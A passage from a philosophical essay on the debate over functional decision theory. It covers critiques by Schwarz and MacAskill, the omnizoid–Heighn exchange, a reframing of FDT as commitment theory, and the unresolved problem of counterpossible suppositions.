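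The restriction to fair problems is itself unclear. Schwarz had asked in 2018 what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT often does better. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's Problem isn't fair either, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and one of their own examples makes it hard to find one. In the example, someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their model FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. The punishment depends only on actions, yet the game seems unfair to her. They would like to compare her score with that of a CDT agent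 in a matching game built around a copy of that agent, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

An FDT agent can also avoid the trap if she expects it. A commenter in the 2023 debate considered a demon who pays a billion dollars to followers of CDT and identifies them by simulating their behaviour in a Newcomb-like problem. The commenter pointed out that an FDT agent who knew about this demon should start taking both boxes. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's Revenge, where FDT agents lose money only if they underestimate how likely the vengeful demon is.

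In April 2023, a reader replied to Schwarz that people often face situations with the structure of Newcomb's Problem. The reader argued that people constantly judge someone's character to decide whether to trust her with money or power, and that a trustworthy person gets the large reward of being trusted but gives up the small gain from betrayal. The reader added that "revengeful demons are (thankfully) rare", and also cited Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town.

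Schwarz replied the next hour that this might be true of people who care only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but that real people also care about integrity, morality, reputation and punishing unfair offers. A traveller who hates breaking her word will pay the driver under CDT too. The reader gave no figures, but it is hard to believe that vengeful demons are as common as people who reward good character. That weakens Schwarz's claim not to know which is more likely, though his reply still explains why everyday trust is weak evidence for FDT in particular.

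### The demon who creates people

In August 2023 omnizoid, then an undergraduate, published an attack on Yudkowsky's reliability that used FDT as an example and took the Blackmail and Procreation cases from Schwarz. On the EA Forum, omnizoid added a case in which a demon whose predictions are almost never wrong creates only people she predicts will cut off their own legs. Existing without legs is better than not existing, and existing with them is better still. The question is whether someone who already exists has any reason to cut off her legs.

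One commenter said yes, and joked that even a demon who only read the EA Forum would now plan to create the commenter and not omnizoid. In reply, omnizoid agreed that it is better to be the kind of person who cuts off her legs, and that anyone who can bind herself in advance to follow FDT in such cases should do so. omnizoid also agreed that an AI that will often face Newcomb's problem should be programmed to take one box. But omnizoid argued that once a person exists, cutting off her legs gains her nothing.

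The commenter then objected that the case was contradictory, because the demon would never have created anyone who was going to keep her legs. omnizoid changed the case so that the demon errs once in a million times. The commenter replied that anyone created by such an error had won a lottery, which was "not a generally winning strategy", but conceded that she could recognise herself as the demon's rare mistake and keep her legs. The concession departs from FDT as the paper presents it. Yudkowsky and Soares's Fiona refuses to pay even when she knows that the blackmailer has mispredicted her.

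The commenter also admitted that it was poorly specified how someone could become a certain kind of agent just by choosing like one. A promise made now was easier to defend, because the commenter expected to keep it as a matter of honour when the time came.

### Acts or agents

The debate between Heighn and omnizoid on LessWrong came down to the same disagreement. omnizoid thought that decision theory is about acts, not kinds of agent, and that people had mistaken FDT's good advice about what to be for advice about what to do. Heighn replied that these are the same question. Every act comes from some decision procedure, and a procedure that produces X makes its owner an agent who does X, so doing X is wise if and only if one should want to be such an agent. Heighn added that the procedure also runs in the head of the demon who is deciding whether to create you, and if it returns "keep the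 legs" there, you won't exist.

Heighn is right that nobody can do X without being an agent who does X. But being such an agent can have effects that the act itself doesn't have, because others may respond to what she would do before she does it. Whether to do X and whether to be an agent who does X have the same answer only if those earlier effects count as reasons for the act. Omnizoid denied that they do, replying that a person makes decisions only after she exists, and by then no decision can reduce her chance of existing.

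In a final post, omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, gave four cases where being rational makes someone worse off:

- a demon pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT
- the demon who creates people makes a mistake and creates a CDT agent, who keeps her legs
- roving gangs beat up followers of FDT
- a demon tortures only very rational people

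The demon with the billion, the gangs and the torturer reward or punish people for their theory, whatever they do. These cases show that holding a correct theory can leave someone worse off, which Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted. They don't refute Heighn's claim, which was about doing X and being an agent who does X, because no act X determines the outcome in these cases. The lucky CDT agent is a better example, because she faces the same situation as an FDT agent and does better by acting differently. Heighn could only reply that most people like her never get created.

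Some readers hoped to end the dispute by avoiding the word "rational". In the comments on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, one asked what real-world effects omnizoid wanted, if FDT made people richer and CDT only let them write in a diary about how rational they were. Another, under the final post, noted that both sides agree that FDT agents get more money in Newcomb's problem and face fewer blackmail demands, and that CDT agents do better once a demand has arrived. The commenter asked what was left to disagree about. Someone answered by replacing "rational" with "useful". One can then ask which act is most useful in this situation, or which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend here, and the answers can differ.

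One person suggested instead that the two sides disagree about values, since FDT agents behave as if they cared equally about every copy of themselves, while CDT agents care only about the copy they happen to be. Wei Dai, whose 2009 proposal Yudkowsky and Soares list as a forerunner of theirs, thought this was fair but denied that it made the dispute merely semantic. Another commenter objected that an FDT agent in the Twin case stays silent even if she doesn't care about her twin at all. The proposer replied that the suggestion was meant for cases such as the transparent boxes, where one copy makes itself worse off for the sake of the others. On this view, an FDT agent in those cases resembles Schwarz's caring CDT agents, except that she cares about other versions of herself, some of whom may never exist.

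Heighn and omnizoid also argued about an objection from the philosopher William MacAskill. Suppose that a lesion makes people likely to take one box and also leads to money being in that box. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thought that if another agent inspected the lesion and put the money in, FDT would switch to one-boxing, although little had changed. Heighn denied this, because an agent who looks only at a lesion isn't modelling anybody's decision procedure. omnizoid insisted that the agent's forecast still depends on what the person will do. Heighn had the stronger argument about this example, since FDT gives the same answer with or without the inspecting agent. But MacAskill also imagined the lesion becoming gradually more complicated until it amounted to a predictor, and Heighn didn't say in reply at what point the recommendation should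 change.

### FDT as a theory of commitment

Elias Schmied's later *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed that both sides could be right if defenders of FDT stopped calling it a decision theory. Everyone agrees that committing in advance to refuse blackmail can be beneficial. Schmied suggested making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who keeps this commitment will act as FDT recommends, without having to believe that she can change the past or that refusing to pay is rational once the demand has arrived.

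Schmied tests the idea on a version of MacAskill's best-known case. You are alone in the universe, facing two transparent boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and the right one contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. Omega predicts your choice and is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. If he had predicted that you would take the left box on seeing a bomb in it, he would have left it empty. Under FDT, you should take the live bomb and burn to death. Schmied's committed agent weeps, curses Omega and reaches for the glitter bomb. But she finds that she can't betray her past self, and she takes the live bomb even though she thinks that doing so makes no sense.

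This concedes most of what Schwarz wanted. He had already allowed that a rational agent might bind herself to take one box and later do so without deciding to. He would still ask what the general commitment covers. Schmied calls it tautologically good, since it includes only what it would have been good to commit to, but someone who makes it in advance still has to guess whether she will meet Newcomb's predictor or the vengeful demon. There is also the problem of a blackmail victim who made no commitment before the demand came. Under FDT she should still refuse, but a commitment made at that point is too late to have deterred the blackmailer. Schmied thinks such cases hardly matter in practice, because almost nobody has had a predictor study them closely enough before they commit.

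Schmied does not prefer this framing. In a later comment, Schmied said that the LessWrong writers were correct but did not properly explain why, and that nobody can say what is rational without getting into metaphysics.

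## Counterfactuals and the unfinished formal theory: what defenders had conceded by 2026

Every FDT verdict in these debates depends on an assumption about what else would change if the theory's output changed. Heighn assumed that the blackmailer's forecast would change. The argument over Procreation stalled because nobody could work out whether the father's choice would change too. Schwarz's technical objections are about this step. To evaluate any option that FDT doesn't recommend, the agent must reason from the counterpossible supposition that FDT recommends it.

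### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz starts from how mathematicians reason about false suppositions. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction, accepting "if there were a largest prime, B would be true" for any B they can derive, however absurd. If FDT's suppositions work like this, the theory fails, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one-boxing to an agent. If FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have held a million dollars, so nobody could calculate an expected payoff for two-boxing.

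Perhaps the agent can somehow avoid drawing every conclusion. Schwarz's next worry is that her probabilities still won't add up. Let *A* be the false proposition that FDT returns a certain output for a certain problem, and let $P_A$ be her probabilities once she supposes it, so that $P_A(A)=1$. She presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, since an agent who has begun to doubt whether 0 = 1 can't work anything out. But some of those elementary facts entail that *A* is false, and in ordinary probability theory whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain. So $P_A(\neg A)=1$ as well, and

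$$P_A(A)+P_A(\neg A)=2,$$

where the sum should be 1.

This is why Schwarz doubted that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT, though he didn't think a new theory needed one. The theorem also assumes that an act is certain to happen once the agent supposes it. FDT seems to violate that condition too, because if it recommended refusing in Blackmail, the victim would probably receive no demand and so would have nothing to refuse.

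Schwarz also asks what else changes when an agent supposes that FDT returned a different output. Philosophers have reasonable accounts of how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But a claim about what FDT returns for an input isn't tied to any time or place, and Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing general claims like that, even when they are possible. Say FDT returns *b* for problem P and *b′* for a different problem P′. If the agent supposes that it returned *a* for P, it is unclear whether she can still assume that it returns *b′* for P′. If she can't, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. For example, she might refuse $1 to a clumsy blackmailer whom she ought to pay, because a version of FDT that paid him would also pay a far more skilful one who wants $10,000.

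The paper's formula suggests that the other outputs don't change, even though the same code produces all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares leave it to whoever draws the graph *G* to decide which outputs are connected.

D, who thought up Fred's wallet and the three autopilots, complained that the supposition can also contradict what the agent sees. When Fred considers keeping the $9, he has to imagine that Alice gave him less on Monday. D asked whether he should then "hallucinate" a smaller sum than the $20 in his pocket.

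### A supposition that could be true

In Schwarz's alternative, the agent supposes only that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, so she doesn't have to suppose that arithmetic is different. Agents of that kind may not follow FDT, but Schwarz didn't think that mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's certainty that she follows FDT, and Schwarz guessed that they had a reason they hadn't given.

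His suggestion avoids the explosion and the incoherence, but it leaves open what else changes when the agent's kind changes. If only the effects of her disposition change, Newcomb's problem gets the result FDT's defenders want, because a predictor who studied her would have foreseen a different choice. So does the smoking case, since a disposition to smoke doesn't cause the lesion. But Twinky's disposition doesn't affect her clone's, since the two only share an origin, so she would hold the clone's choice fixed and confess.

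If she treats the kind of agent she is as evidence, she stays silent, but she also gives up smoking, because being the kind who smokes is evidence that she has the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes this objection to a similar proposal, on which the agent asks how much she would expect to have if she learned what her algorithm does. The post also considers counting only what she would learn about other algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. That fails if an algorithm checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke.

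Yudkowsky and Soares may have based their counterfactuals on a mathematical fact, the output of a decision function, because twins can share a function that an agent does not share with her lesion. They must then explain how to suppose that fact false.

### Whether CDT has the same problem

Defenders of FDT often answer that CDT needs impossible suppositions too. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their paper that a CDT agent imagines her physical action changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagreed. He thought that when an agent considers taking one box, she imagines a scenario in which her decision function returns one-boxing. He considered this plausible even for Pearl's version of CDT and certain for the versions of David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms.

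The rebuttal works if "your decision function" means whichever function your brain carries out, because a brain could have carried out a different one. If the phrase names one particular function, Schwarz's scenario is as impossible as FDT's, but a CDT agent doesn't need to think about her choice in those terms.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill repeated the worries about explosion and coherence. He tried to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, the sum from the calculator example in the FDT paper. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he arrived at a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. He considered FDT a "promissory note" because no one had explained which world to imagine instead.

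Abram Demski, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, had commented on MacAskill's draft and answered him at length. Demski argued that every theory faces the problem, because physics is mathematics, and so a question about how the physical world might have gone is ultimately a question about how mathematics might have gone. Someone objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and then ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed, and that this question has a definite answer even though the change would break the laws of physics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

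Demski also pointed out that an EDT agent is in trouble if she can prove in advance what she will do, because she then has to evaluate acts she knows she won't perform. A CDT agent, too, starts from a graph that somebody has to supply, and Demski wasn't sure that this causal graph is easier to learn than logical connections are. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. He admitted, though, that a robot that learned logical connections this way would do so by "unprincipled accident".

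Similar arguments appeared in June 2026 in comments on the LessWrong copy of the Bentham's Bulldog post, which quotes Schwarz's rebuttal. One commenter called the rebuttal "a dubious move". On Lewis's account, you look at the closest possible world in which you act differently, but the commenter doubted that there is always a fact about which world that is. Another conceded that it is unclear how to construct graphs of logical dependence, but thought causal graphs have almost the same problem because Pearl's definitions are fairly circular.

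CDT does have these unresolved problems, but having too many possible worlds to choose from is a milder difficulty than having none. People can also test a causal graph by changing one thing and watching what happens, whereas nobody can make a function return something it doesn't return. Elias Schmied, who is sympathetic to FDT, adds in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) that every theory has an agent consider things that won't happen, but only FDT has her imagine that her choice could make her own situation impossible.

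### Attempts to avoid the impossibility

Schwarz's explosion worry applies only if FDT's suppositions work like those in a proof by contradiction. People sometimes reason about mathematical falsehoods without inferring that every statement is true. Another of the 2026 commenters mentioned tests for prime numbers. In the widely used Miller–Rabin test, a computer picks numbers at random and checks whether any of them is a "witness" that a large odd number *n* is not prime. If *n* is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers it can pick from are witnesses. So if *n* was initially as likely to be prime as not, and twenty random picks include no witness, the chance that *n* isn't prime is below one in a trillion.

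When *n* is prime, that calculation includes the probability of the result on the impossible supposition that *n* isn't prime. It still gives a sensible answer because it needs only a general theorem about numbers that aren't prime. An FDT agent has to know what else would be different, and she has no comparable theorem to work that out from.

Demski offered logical induction as a partial answer to the coherence worry. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It keeps many useful properties of ordinary probability without requiring an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows, so she can be sure of arithmetic and still unsure what her own function will return. Demski thought this a substantial reply, but he added that it had not yet provided the counterfactuals FDT needs, only a kind of conditional probability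 closer to EDT. It also doesn't justify the claim about Joyce's theorem, which assumes ordinary coherence, so someone would have to prove a new theorem.

A commenter in the January 2019 LessWrong discussion, replying to dxu, suggested erasing information instead. If a blackmailer threatens only people who will pay, then someone who has received a threat cannot refuse, so she has no decision to make. To give her two options, we have to forget something about her situation. If we forget that she has received a threat, two consistent possibilities remain. Either she pays and gets blackmailed, or she isn't the kind of person who pays, and she doesn't get blackmailed. The second is better, though the comment names the first, evidently by mistake. On this account her decision doesn't change the past. Both are fixed, and both are different in the imagined alternative.

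This proposal needs no impossible suppositions and is close to Schwarz's own idea about kinds of agent. But the blackmailer in his example is fallible, so the victim already has two possible acts and doesn't need to erase anything. Paying $1 is better if she keeps the information, while refusing is better if she erases it and the blackmailer is accurate enough. The proposal therefore needs a rule for what to erase, and Schwarz would reject any rule that erases the demand.

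Demski's main answer to MacAskill was to point to a related theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Demski understood FDT as an umbrella term for theories of this type, so on this reading some of its vagueness was deliberate. Under UDT, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to everything she might observe. She picks the one with the highest expected utility according to her initial probabilities. If we can draw the problem as a one-player game tree, UDT gives a precise answer and the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. Heighn's comparison of $9p-9$ with $-p$ in Blackmail was in effect a calculation of this kind.

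Demski also mentioned a toy theory called modal UDT, which bases its notion of possibility on provability logic. In this theory, an agent whose program allows her to do only one thing still has several well-defined possibilities to compare, because what counts as possible depends on what she can prove.

These models show that theories in FDT's family can give definite answers. But drawing the tree for Blackmail requires assuming that the forecast varies with the victim's policy, and Schwarz and MacAskill wanted that connection explained. Demski acknowledged that UDT is hard to apply to realistic situations, and that his game trees don't cover several players or uncertainty about mathematics.

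### Heighn's reply to Schwarz

None of those answers was addressed to Schwarz. Heighn did write to him, but didn't try to solve the problem. The January 2022 reaction mentioned Schwarz's open questions about the paper only to call them irrelevant to the post. Schwarz replied in the comments that they were relevant because FDT "isn't actually a theory, unlike CDT and EDT", and he doubted that anyone could spell it out properly. Heighn answered that the questions might well matter in general, but that the post was meant to deal with points that were clearly wrong or unfair.

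That is a reasonable limit for a short post. But Heighn also argued there that FDT does better than CDT in Schwarz's cases, and nobody can judge how well a theory does without knowing what it recommends. James's unit tests had the same gap, since they require a version of FDT that someone could program.

### When two algorithms are similar enough

Even if somebody explained how to imagine FDT returning a different output, the agent would still need to know who else would act differently as a result. MacAskill doubted that there is a fact about this even for simple machines. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same in both countries, but they compute the same thing in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill thought that nothing in the machines themselves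 determines which interpretation is right.

One reply to MacAskill was that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that the outputs of either can be translated into those of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. But such translations are easy to find, and MacAskill pointed out that on most accounts of computation a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy were isomorphic to FDT's algorithm, an agent imagining a different output would have to imagine a different economy too. Demski agreed that a successful account must avoid this consequence and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

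In 2026 a LessWrong commenter showed how an agent might prove that she is linked to a twin who isn't quite identical. The agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. Their programs are in two languages that are the same except that capital and small letters are swapped. She assumes that FDT cooperates in her situation and considers the steps that led to that decision. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives another valid series of steps, so FDT also cooperates for an agent in a blue room whose twin is in a red one. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates too. By the same argument, he defects if she does, so she cooperates.

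The argument requires exact symmetry between the two agents. It also works only until she has worked out her own choice. Once she has proved that she will cooperate, the assumption that she defects leads to a contradiction, from which she can derive anything.

Most people are linked more loosely, if at all. MacAskill described a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Demski thought there might be a weak connection even here. Perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, which is part of why one of them takes both boxes. If she had taken one box, the rest of that tenth might have done so too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction. Demski also suggested treating such connections as subjective, like a Bayesian's starting probabilities. Two agents following FDT could then properly disagree about what it recommends, and he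 accepted that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* described similarity as a second unsolved problem, separate from counterpossibles. Solving only counterpossibles would yield what the commenter called "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with copies of itself that have the same source code. To handle agents that aren't exact copies, FDT needs a test of whether they are similar enough, and no such test exists. The commenter also criticized UDT. In its later version, UDT 1.1, agents must even go through the possible policies in the same order, since otherwise two of them could choose different policies that are equally good.

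The same commenter warned against imitating FDT's verdicts without having the decision procedure that makes them safe. For example, someone playing the prisoner's dilemma against a machine notices that it has cooperated with FDT agents, concludes that an FDT agent would cooperate, and does so. The machine defects because it has correctly predicted that this person would cooperate whatever it did.

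Even people who know FDT well can disagree about what it recommends. Bentham's Bulldog imagined a gene that matches people's choice of boxes 99.9% of the time. One predictor checks for the gene. Another runs a simulation that is equally accurate and wrong in the same cases, so the two predictors always agree. Either predictor puts $3,000 in the first box if she predicts that the person will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second box always holds $1,000. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT absurdly recommends taking both boxes if the predictor used the gene, but only the first if she used the simulation.

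Two commenters answered that FDT recommends taking both boxes either way. One reasoned that a simulation that always agrees with the gene can't depend on what FDT recommends. That may be right, but the argument is about what would happen if FDT's output were different, and the paper contains no rule for checking it.

### What defenders conceded

Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged from the start that they couldn't say how to construct their graphs. Some later defenders conceded more. One commenter, who offered to debate a critic of FDT, called the theory a major advance, but "broken in particular ways". The commenter rejected the assumption that each physical system corresponds to a single function, and the decision to model the link between agent and predictor as a logical counterfactual. The commenter thought that there is no objective fact about what it would mean for a function to equal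 something it doesn't equal, and that it would be more honest to admit that the theory isn't ready to be formalised. This is very close to Schwarz's position, but the commenter had read his post years earlier and wasn't convinced that any of his arguments was fatal.

Replying to MacAskill in 2019, Demski called the problem of specifying logical counterfactuals "a grave difficulty". He said it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid the problem, but he didn't believe any could. One of his reasons was his argument about physics, which he later withdrew. Another member of the institute's staff, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defended FDT's verdict in MacAskill's bomb case. But this person conceded that moving from considering only what lies downstream of a choice to considering everything "does need justification", and that the case for it had been less compelling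 than it should be.

Schmied's post quotes Scott Garrabrant, also of the institute, who described the FDT paper as a "not-fully-formal attempt" to persuade readers to identify with their algorithm rather than their body. If that was the aim, Schwarz held the paper to a standard it wasn't written to meet. But a referee could hardly have known that, because the paper presents a formula and claims a representation theorem.

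In a 2026 response to Schmied, Wei Dai said that progress in this area had "significantly stalled" and that he knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to his own UDT. He also explained why mathematical suppositions are harder to make sense of than ordinary ones. An agent can justify ignoring what she has observed by believing that all possible worlds exist, including those where she would have observed something else, but it seems to make no sense to believe that impossible worlds exist too. Schmied also quotes an earlier remark by Dai that the institute might have interested more philosophers if it had said that this line of thought shows decision theory to be "more deeply puzzling than anyone had previously realized", instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance.
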